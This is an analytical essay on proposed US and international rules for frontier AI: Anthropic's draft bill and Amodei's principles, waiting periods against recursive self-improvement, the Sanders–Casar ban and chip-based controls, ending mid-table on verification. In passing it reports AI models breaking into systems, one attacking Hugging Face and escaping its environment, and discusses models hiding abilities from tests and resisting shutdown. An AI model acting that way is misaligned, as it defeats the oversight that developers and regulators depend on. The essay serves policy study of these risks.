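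To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but the draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not write safety standards later, so Congress would have to pass a new law to tighten the rules.

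Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. The court's role is easier to defend than the rest, since a judge can protect a company from an administration that dislikes it. But a law could let officials block a model immediately and still give the developer the same protection through a quick appeal.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language that did not include everything the company wanted.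 The draft departed from Amodei's position in June, when he wanted the government to authorise and inspect any private evaluators.

Amodei's essay of November 30 took a stricter line than the draft on several of the disputed points.

| | June framework | Draft published in October | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
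| Power to block | Government may block or deter deployment | Government must convince a court of an imminent risk | Government may block releases, training and internal use, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws on frontier safety | Federal law may override them only if it is at least as strong as the framework | Federal law would override them | Federal law should mainly be a minimum, and states could go further in most areas |

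Amodei also wrote that companies that obey the new rules should still be open to lawsuits over harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These are large changes in six weeks. Anthropic's next draft for Congress will be better evidence of what the company wants than the essay is.

### Risk assessments and outside tests

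The November essay sets out five principles for legislation. The first would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Such a rule would cover unreleased models like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

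A company can get its own assessment badly wrong, as OpenAI did in its safety case for the September training run. Writing assumptions down helps outsiders find such mistakes, but only if they can compare those assumptions with what happened. Germer (2026) makes a similar complaint about the FRONTIER Act in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent checks.

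Amodei's second principle is mandatory testing for risks including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. Lifland (2026) supports this power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls, because nobody can assess these risks well today. He would still rather have officials make those calls than companies assessing their own products.

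Finding enough competent auditors may be harder than paying for them. If ten developers each needed a monthly review, and each review took six specialists a month, the system would need only 60 full-time specialists, costing $30 million a year at $500,000 each. By comparison, the think tank IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI, at least $84 million a year. But people with the right skills can usually earn more at the companies they would be auditing, and a rushed expansion would fill the jobs with people who could check paperwork but couldn't audit a training run.

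Auditors may also favour the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the top ratings turned out to be far too generous. Licensing evaluators would help, since one that approved a dangerous model could lose its licence. A regulator could go further by assigning evaluators itself and paying them with fees from developers, so that no developer could choose a lenient one.

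### Evaluators inside the companies

The third principle would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, which was also the first step of Amodei's September plan. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as the finished models.

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with access close to an employee's could look for what the company left out. Before the Hugging Face attack, an evaluator would have had no more information than OpenAI's staff, but someone whose only job was to look for warning signs might have recognised the ones the staff missed.

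Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. That was a strong objection to the September version, in which a company volunteered to let evaluators in and could presumably change its mind. The November version largely resolves it by making access a legal duty and giving the government power to act on what evaluators find. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

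### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency make it much longer. He does not want to ban all use of AI in AI research, because companies have used models for years for routine work such as filtering data.

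During the wait, researchers could still use the previous model, so how much the rule slowed them would depend on how much better the new one was. The table shows what share of the newest model's help researchers would get from a model held back for various periods, including the nine months that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests. It is based on the assumption that the help AI gives to research doubles at a steady rate.

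| AI's help to research doubles every | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 92% | 71% | 21% |
| 60 days | 85% | 50% | 4% |
| 20 days | 62% | 13% | Under 0.01% |

A waiting period therefore has little effect while progress is gradual and a large one if AI research starts to accelerate sharply. The real effect would be less extreme than the bottom row suggests, because the wait would itself slow the doubling. People who doubt that AI will ever speed up its own development so dramatically should find the rule easier to accept, because if they are right, it will delay companies very little.

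Forecasters who model the proposal expect a modest delay. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gets a similar result for superintelligence, but it uses a model from Lifland's group, so it is not independent confirmation.

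In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. If these estimates are roughly right, his initial 60-day waiting period would provide only a fraction of that time. An agency could lengthen the period, and Amodei presents it as one of several measures, but a legislature that passed only the 60-day version would not achieve what he says is needed.

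Anthropic's voluntary version is weaker still. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks companies should stop, could hardly find words for how inadequate he considers it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The waits would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models. Lifland, who is less critical, expects a delay of about two to four weeks if Anthropic's wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, and sees some value in practising the technique.

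Anthropic has also put off training its next model from November to January, and more than 100 staff are moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and was not responding to an incident. He considers the six-week delay "very substantial". That may be true commercially, but Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues.

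### How could officials measure the pace of AI?

The fifth principle is to moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what this means or how to enforce it. He expects governments to try it anyway, and worries that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has prepared a better one.

A law would need something to measure. The table lists four possibilities, based mainly on the work of the AI Futures Project.

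| Quantity | Possible rule | How a company could get round it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research | Have a friendly customer produce training data; call other research "safety" | Ban training on customers' data or bought AI-generated data; make companies publish the safety work |
| Score on a capability index | A maximum rise each year | Train the model to do badly on the tests | Retrain it on similar tasks to bring out hidden ability; keep some tests private |
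| Age of models used in AI research | No model that finished training in the past nine months | Declare training finished early, then keep adding "minor" updates | Restart the clock after any significant update |
| Estimated risk | At most a 1% chance of catastrophe per month | Press the assessors for lower estimates | Average several assessors, with the same weights for every company |

The rule on computing power would leave 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from other research, since much research is both. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the share set aside for safety. A company that used this share for ordinary research would pay the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors. But companies might refuse to run safety experiments on their best systems if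 they had to publish every detail, so the group would allow some redactions and start with a safety share of only 5%.

A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. Suppose a developer spends half its computing power on research, and a new rule cuts that to 5%. If its total computing power triples every year, it will have as much for research as it did before the rule in just over two years. Better methods would also let it get more from each chip. Officials would have to keep lowering the percentage, or set a limit in FLOP.

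Regulators could use a capability index, which combines many tests into one score, to decide when to intervene. The index would be less useful as the limit itself, because a company can't know a model's exact score until it has trained the model, and by then any dangerous abilities already exist. The score can also rise because a model has become better at something harmless.

A rule on the age of models avoids both problems. Auditors could check dates in a company's records, and the rule would tighten automatically as progress sped up. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model counted as AI research. Companies would ask for exceptions for safety work and monitoring, and they could mislabel other work to fit each exception.

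A limit on risk comes closest to what most people want from a speed limit, since it would let a company advance quickly if it could do so safely. It would also reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But it is hard to decide how much risk to allow. The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example of what might be achievable while the United States stays ahead of China, and compares it with the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 17 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%. Voters might reasonably ask why any company should be allowed to take such a risk.

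Assessors also could not estimate the risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%. A government could exploit that uncertainty to punish a company it disliked, whereas a limit on computing power would apply to every company equally. The AI Futures Project originally thought a risk limit would be the ideal rule if a government could prepare it properly. By December, Lifland was citing a newer post from the group that argued against a risk limit for now. He favours caps on the computing power used for AI research, while Amodei puts more hope in blocking models that reach certain capabilities before safety and security have caught up.

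IFP proposes applying limits only once automated AI research crosses a threshold that careful analysis links to severe risks. The government would then encourage companies to move staff and computing power to safety research, or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Even with these limits, progress could be much faster than it is today. Waiting for the threshold would avoid slowing companies down for a danger that might never appear, but officials would need to notice in time that it had been crossed. If AI research accelerated sharply and officials spent a few months arguing over whether a company had crossed the threshold, the limits could come too late.

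In the near future, model age and computing use look like the most practical things to limit, because auditors could check both against company records. Both are crude measures of danger, so a regulator would also need tests of what the models can do.

### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. If audits and security cost $20 million a year, they would take up 4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.05% at one with $40 billion. Anthropic's June thresholds would exempt most small developers, which removes much of this disadvantage. A company approaching the thresholds would still face a sudden jump in costs, and might prefer to sell itself to a larger rival.

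The design of a speed limit also affects which companies it favours. A rule that let every company spend 5% of its computing power on research would favour whoever owned the most chips. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would instead favour the leader's rivals, who could catch up while it waited. Amodei's proposal for a waiting period is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic's lead.

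The leaked draft fits a different form of regulatory capture, in which a company tries to weaken the rules for itself. Mowshowitz, as Hashim quotes him, thinks Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether it could enforce them against everyone. Capture could also happen later, if evaluators hoped to work for the companies they inspected. Banning them from taking such jobs for a few years would reduce this danger, but it would also shrink the already small pool of auditors.

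### Could companies slow down without a law?

Competitors that agree to limit what they sell may break US antitrust law. On September 18, six days after the leading companies endorsed a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

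The subscribers will need facts that suggest an actual agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour by competitors, such as a series of similar posts, is not enough by itself. The law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But a private deal to delay models or limit research would be much riskier legally, and fear of lawsuits could discourage even useful talks about safety.

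A law would mostly solve this problem, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need a deal with its rivals. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but companies might use a broad exemption to keep prices high. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

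Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, offer a voluntary alternative to mandatory testing in their Stop Rogue AI Act. A voluntary scheme lets officials start before they have settled every definition, change the tests as they learn, and avoid giving a hostile administration the power to shut a company down. Companies may also share more information with people who can't fine them.

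The least careful company is the most likely to stay out of a voluntary scheme. Amodei argues that even if most developers behave well, a single company that doesn't could endanger the public. Companies that take part can still choose what to reveal. Google, for example, disclosed its models' break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them.

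## What would a pause or a ban involve?

As Common Dreams reported, Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their voluntary scheme on September 3, 2026. The same day, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced AI below that level.

Sanders had already asked the companies to stop voluntarily. According to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg in August, reminded them that their companies had promised to stop or pause if their AI became too risky to control, and warned that senators would act if they did not stop. The Office of Senator Sanders later said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That was harsh on OpenAI, which had recently paused some of its training for two weeks. But the promises are weak,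 because each company decides when the risk is high enough to stop or pause.

### What Sanders and Casar would ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban building superintelligence as well as deploying it, so a company could not keep such a system for its own researchers. Its definition of superintelligence is broad and rather vague, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to make it workable.

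Stan reports that the pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call, companies would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

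For AI below the level of superintelligence, Sanders and Casar's bill would lead to a licensing system in which a company needs permission before it starts training a model. This would be stricter than Amodei's November plan, which would let a company train a model unless officials stopped it.

News reports disagree about whether the bill has been introduced. On September 3 Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" and Axios noted that the full text was not out, but MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced it that day. The sponsors published the text on September 23. Stan described this as the introduction, while Roll Call wrote the same afternoon that the proposal was "as-yet unnumbered". Congress numbers a bill when a member formally introduces it, so MeriTalk's date was too early, and the formal introduction came on September 23 at the earliest. The bill had not become law by early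 December. If both houses do not pass it before the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to start again.

Cappelletti reports that several current employees of AI companies support the bill. They include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, an AI safety campaigner at the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

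### How long would the pause last?

The pause has conditions instead of an end date, and new agencies can take years to become fully operational. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. It opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. The new department would also have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay very well, and the requirement that it be "fully staffed" is hard to meet, since few government departments ever are.

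The conditions would give the president a lot of influence over how long the pause lasted. A president who wanted to prolong it could leave senior jobs empty, while one who disliked it, as Trump presumably would, could hire quickly and approve weak rules. Congress could prevent both by setting a minimum standard for the rules and a date by which it would vote on whether to continue the pause.

Progress might also be unusually fast once the pause ended. If developers' computing power kept tripling every year, they would have nine times as much after two years. Research could continue on models below the threshold, and if the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, developers would by then need only an eighth as much for the same performance. Together, these changes would be equivalent to 72 times the original computing power. This is an extreme case,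 because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not train new models. The department could also raise the permitted size of a training run gradually.

### Removing abilities and destroying models

The department would monitor frontier models throughout their development and use. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, it would also supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities like subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks".

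Nobody has a reliable way to remove such abilities. Training a model to refuse mostly hides an ability. Leaving the relevant material out of the training data is more thorough, but it requires retraining the model. It also works badly for hacking, because a model that can write and repair software already has much of what an attacker needs. The ability to resist shutdown is even harder to remove, since any agent that can run commands on a computer could in principle block its own shutdown. Officials would have to test whether the model actually does so.

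The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company can delete a model's weights and backups, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists, and destroying a published open-weight model is practically impossible. If a court read the ban broadly enough to cover a current model, the department might have to destroy a product that millions of people use.

A company that broke or tried to get around the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk, means it would be forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. That would frighten a rich company far more than a fine, but prosecutors might hesitate to use it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had about 28,000 American employees, collapsed after its conviction in 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. The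 staff of a dissolved company would also keep their knowledge, and a court would have to prevent anyone from buying the model weights.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. That threat could lead staff to hide accidents. Much of what the public knows about this year's break-ins comes from the companies' own reports, and engineers might have written less if those reports could be used to convict them. Antitrust law offers a partial solution. Its leniency programme protects the first member of a cartel to confess, and a similar rule could protect people who promptly report a model that turns out to be more capable than they expected.

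### Stopping construction instead of training

Six months earlier, Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez had tried a less direct method, the data-centre moratorium. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, describes the moratorium's purpose as slowing AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Sanders introduced the Senate version of the bill on March 25, and it went to the commerce committee.

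The U.S. Senate bill covers any site used to develop or run AI at scale. It also covers other sites above 20 megawatts that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Companies could not build or upgrade such sites until Congress had passed laws that share AI's economic gains, require the government to review AI products before release, give affected communities a veto over new data centres, and prevent those data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change. Many of these conditions have little to do with superintelligence. They would attract supporters who care about their electricity bills, but would also make the moratorium much harder to end.

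A construction ban is easier to enforce than a training ban, because a training run looks much like any other heavy use of the same chips. An inspector can see a building site, and a large data centre needs permits and a grid connection. The energy secretary could also inspect sites and demand documents.

But halting construction would leave companies free to train models in existing data centres. Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders and AOC Want to Pump the Brakes on AI Development* counted 4,000 American data centres in operation and nearly 3,000 planned or under construction, though many of these do little AI work. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A 20-megawatt site could then run about 14,000 chips and reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in three weeks.

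The two bills would therefore have nearly opposite weaknesses. The moratorium would let models keep improving on existing hardware, while a training pause would stop the largest runs but let companies stockpile chips. Combining them would avoid the sudden jump when the pause ended, but it would also make AI more expensive for hospitals and schools.

The moratorium bill would also ban exports of AI chips and related hardware to countries without comparable protections. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first, so the United States would cut off most of its allies as well as its rivals.

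### ControlAI's campaign

The campaign group ControlAI has also put similar proposals to lawmakers outside the United States. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, Britain, Canada and Germany, and has the support of over 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada. The statement that the British supporters signed calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems rather than a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the group's head, Miotti (2026), urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

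ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. An inspector could not test for that safely, so a ban would have to target earlier signs. The group's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prohibit AI that improves other AI at machine speed and AI that can break out of its environment, and would require licences for large training runs. The rule on breaking out would probably have made OpenAI's research model illegal once it reached Hugging Face. It would be less useful for preventing escapes, because a developer may not learn that a model can escape until it does.

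### Aguirre's limits on computing power

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes enforcing limits partly through the chips themselves. Many phones already contain hardware that makes them useless to a thief, and he thinks AI chips could use similar features. A chip could be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would cap the size of a cluster. It could also stop after a set amount of computation until it received a new permit, so a regulator could switch a model off by withholding the next permit.

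A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server.

These features would take years to spread because companies already own huge numbers of chips without them. Until then, regulators would have to rely mainly on audits, sales records and whistleblowers.

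In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre also suggests capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP and the computation used to run a model at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The training cap is a hundred times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause, so it is less strict but easier to enforce. The table shows this for a 100-day training run on the chips in the data-centre example.

| Limit on training compute | Chips needed | Electricity needed |
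|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Sanders–Casar pause) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's cap) | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A site that uses 400 megawatts needs as much electricity as roughly 300,000 American homes and would be very hard to hide, whereas many ordinary data centres use 4 megawatts. But a high cap weakens as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given result has kept halving every eight months since Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would now achieve what took 10²⁷ then. Governments would need to keep lowering the cap, and it would become harder to enforce each time.

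Below the cap, Aguirre would rely on liability, with the strictest rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is intelligent but narrow, and a driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. Everyone responsible for a system strong in all three would be strictly liable for the harm it caused. Victims would not have to prove carelessness and could recover the full cost from any one of the responsible parties. Today's best AI agents already come close to this combination of traits.

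Liability would encourage companies to choose safer designs, and insurers would probably demand tests. But liability works badly for the worst disasters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $1 billion. No court would exist to award damages after human extinction, which is why Aguirre wants to prohibit the most powerful systems.

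### Is supervision enough?

The case for prohibition begins with the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous before its release. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, argues that such a system would threaten everyone even before its developer used it internally, so testing it before release would be too late. MIRI therefore criticises the Hawley–Blumenthal bill for not requiring disclosure before training starts, although it calls the bill a great first step.

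Strict supervision could meet part of this objection. Amodei's November plan would let officials stop training and internal use, and a regulator could require tests at several points during a run. Such supervision would still be inadequate if a model's abilities jumped between tests, or if the model had learned to hide them. Supporters of a ban also doubt that officials would say no to a company that had already spent billions of dollars on a model. Officials would not have to make that decision if there were a limit on what companies may start.

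In July, the campaign of Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who ran for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. By September he thought this did not go far enough and supported a pause, according to Common Dreams. A drug regulator can usually rely on trials in which a bad drug harms a limited number of people, but nobody knows how to run such a trial of superintelligence.

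This is a strong argument for not building superintelligence until someone knows how to do so safely, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because safety methods could improve. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow its prohibition to be lifted if they did, whereas Congress would have to repeal the ban that Sanders and Casar propose. The argument also gives less support to pausing all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that GPT-4 crossed without causing a catastrophe.

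### What would a delay cost?

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called the bill "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that better AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He said these benefits are already tangible, while many of the worst risks are speculative. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

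Delaying advanced AI could lead to millions of deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, postponing it by a year would result in about 6 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by about 0.07 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to cut that chance by about 0.4 points.

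The calculation favours delay for someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10%, because 0.4 points is a small part of that risk, but no delay could be worth it for someone who puts the risk at one in a million. The calculation also assumes that the pause works. If it only let less careful developers take the lead, more people would die and the risk would be no lower. However, a year's delay in AI might delay cures by less than a year, since trials and approvals take up much of the time.

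Supporters reply that many of the benefits don't need superintelligence. Their best example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein structures and whose creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold for the pause. Doctors and scientists could also keep using existing general models, unless the ban covered them.

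Narrow AI could not replace general models in everything, though. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over decades, and many diseases have no comparable data. General models have also started to do things that no narrow program has done. A long pause would probably sacrifice some important discoveries. The permanent ban would sacrifice less in the near term, because today's models already offer many benefits that hospitals and businesses have barely begun to use.

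### Secret work and state power

A ban might lead developers to move their research to secret laboratories, where outsiders would know less about it than they do now. The table suggests that this is a serious problem at 10²⁵ FLOP but much less serious at 10²⁷. Secrecy would also make it harder to hire researchers, raise money and sell the results. A government could avoid most of these difficulties, so secret state projects are more worrying than rogue companies.

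That is also a reason to be careful about the new department. It would see every company's plans, decide who could build advanced AI and have inspectors at every stage, and the president could dismiss its secretary. A president could use those powers to punish critics or obtain the best models for the security services. Sanders and Casar's summary forbids any "person or entity" to build superintelligence, but courts usually presume that "person" in a federal law does not include the government. Congress should state plainly that the ban covers the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

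The government already has some of this power without the safeguards. LawAI argues that when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's model Fable in June, it improvised, using legally questionable powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. A statute could make abuse harder by requiring written reasons, a quick appeal and reports to Congress, but a department with this much information would still be dangerous if its leaders wanted to misuse it.

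Amodei makes the more basic objection that stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, because he expects authoritarian states to continue and thinks companies can build powerful AI safely. Supporters of a ban can answer that feasibility depends partly on people like him. In February, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. His confidence that companies can build powerful AI safely is harder to accept after a year in which several lost track of what their models were doing.

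Casar told reporters that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American pause would begin before any other country had signed one.

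## Could limits hold across borders?

The usual objection to a pause in one country is that it hands the lead to a country that keeps going.

Suppose the United States stopped training frontier models for a year while China carried on. If Chinese developers began three months behind and kept up their pace, they would lead for the last nine months of the pause. By then their AI might be doing much of the research on its successors, and American companies might never catch up. Chinese developers would decide how carefully to test the most powerful systems, and the Chinese government could use them for surveillance or war. The dangers that led to the pause would remain, and the United States would have less influence over them.

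Anthropic makes part of this argument in an essay on two scenarios for 2028. It wants democracies to lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI, and it says their main task is to "avoid squandering our advantage". Some supporters of a halt accept that one country stopping alone would achieve little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI estimated that if the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They want the two countries to stop together.

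### How far behind is China?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each one's benchmark score. On December 3, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew because no better open-weight model was released in the following month. On a different index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

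Neither figure covers unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. A three-month lead also matters more when progress is fast. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a model with a 93-day lead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long.

China is much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that this data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in the country, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They put that at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If each H100-equivalent performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take almost a year at Horinger and less than four weeks at Colossus 2.

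Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's chips will provide roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

American policy could quickly change this. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. China also has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, write that building power plants on a huge scale could help it narrow the gap.

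Chinese developers have stayed close despite this, partly because following is cheaper than leading. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists three kinds of American help: Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside it, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies use to train their own. In November, the US government and the American laboratories moved to block all three. Parekh's newsletter shows the American lead growing to nine months, from between three and six.

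This weakens the race objection somewhat. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would soon run out of better American models to learn from, and they would need far more computing power of their own to move ahead. They would probably reach today's frontier within months but advance more slowly after that. The United States would still probably lose its lead in a long pause, but later and by a smaller margin than the simple calculation implies.

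### Race or negotiate?

People who want to hurry can argue that a three-month lead leaves no time to spare, and that companies waste an advantage in chips if they don't use it. The same figures also support a deal. Three months is probably too short to solve the safety problems of superintelligence, so winning by that margin would not make anyone much safer. China has a reason to limit a contest in which it has so few chips.

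How each country expects the gap to change matters as much as its current size. If Chinese leaders think their power plants and chip factories will soon close it, they may prefer to delay negotiating. If the new American restrictions widen it, China has more reason to negotiate, but American politicians may see less need to.

The objection is also much stronger against some limits than others. Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period to cause a delay of about two months, which is shorter than the current lead. Outside tests that take a few weeks would cause even less delay. A two-year pause by one country would last several times as long as the lead.

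Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The controls preserve America's bargaining power, although Chinese officials could see them as evidence that the United States wants to win the race rather than limit it. Scher and colleagues would offer China more. Their draft agreement would normally let members sell AI chips to each other but not to countries that stayed out. That would give China a strong reason to join, but it would worry anyone who expects China to cheat.

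### What could inspectors detect?

To enforce a limit on training, each side would have to find the other's chips and then check what they were being used for. Finding the chips is easier, because few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine these factories need, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory, though China's growing domestic industry would make this harder.

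Chips already in use are a bigger problem. The table draws mainly on Scher and colleagues' ratings of each method for checking on another country. These ratings are their judgements, not the results of trials.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
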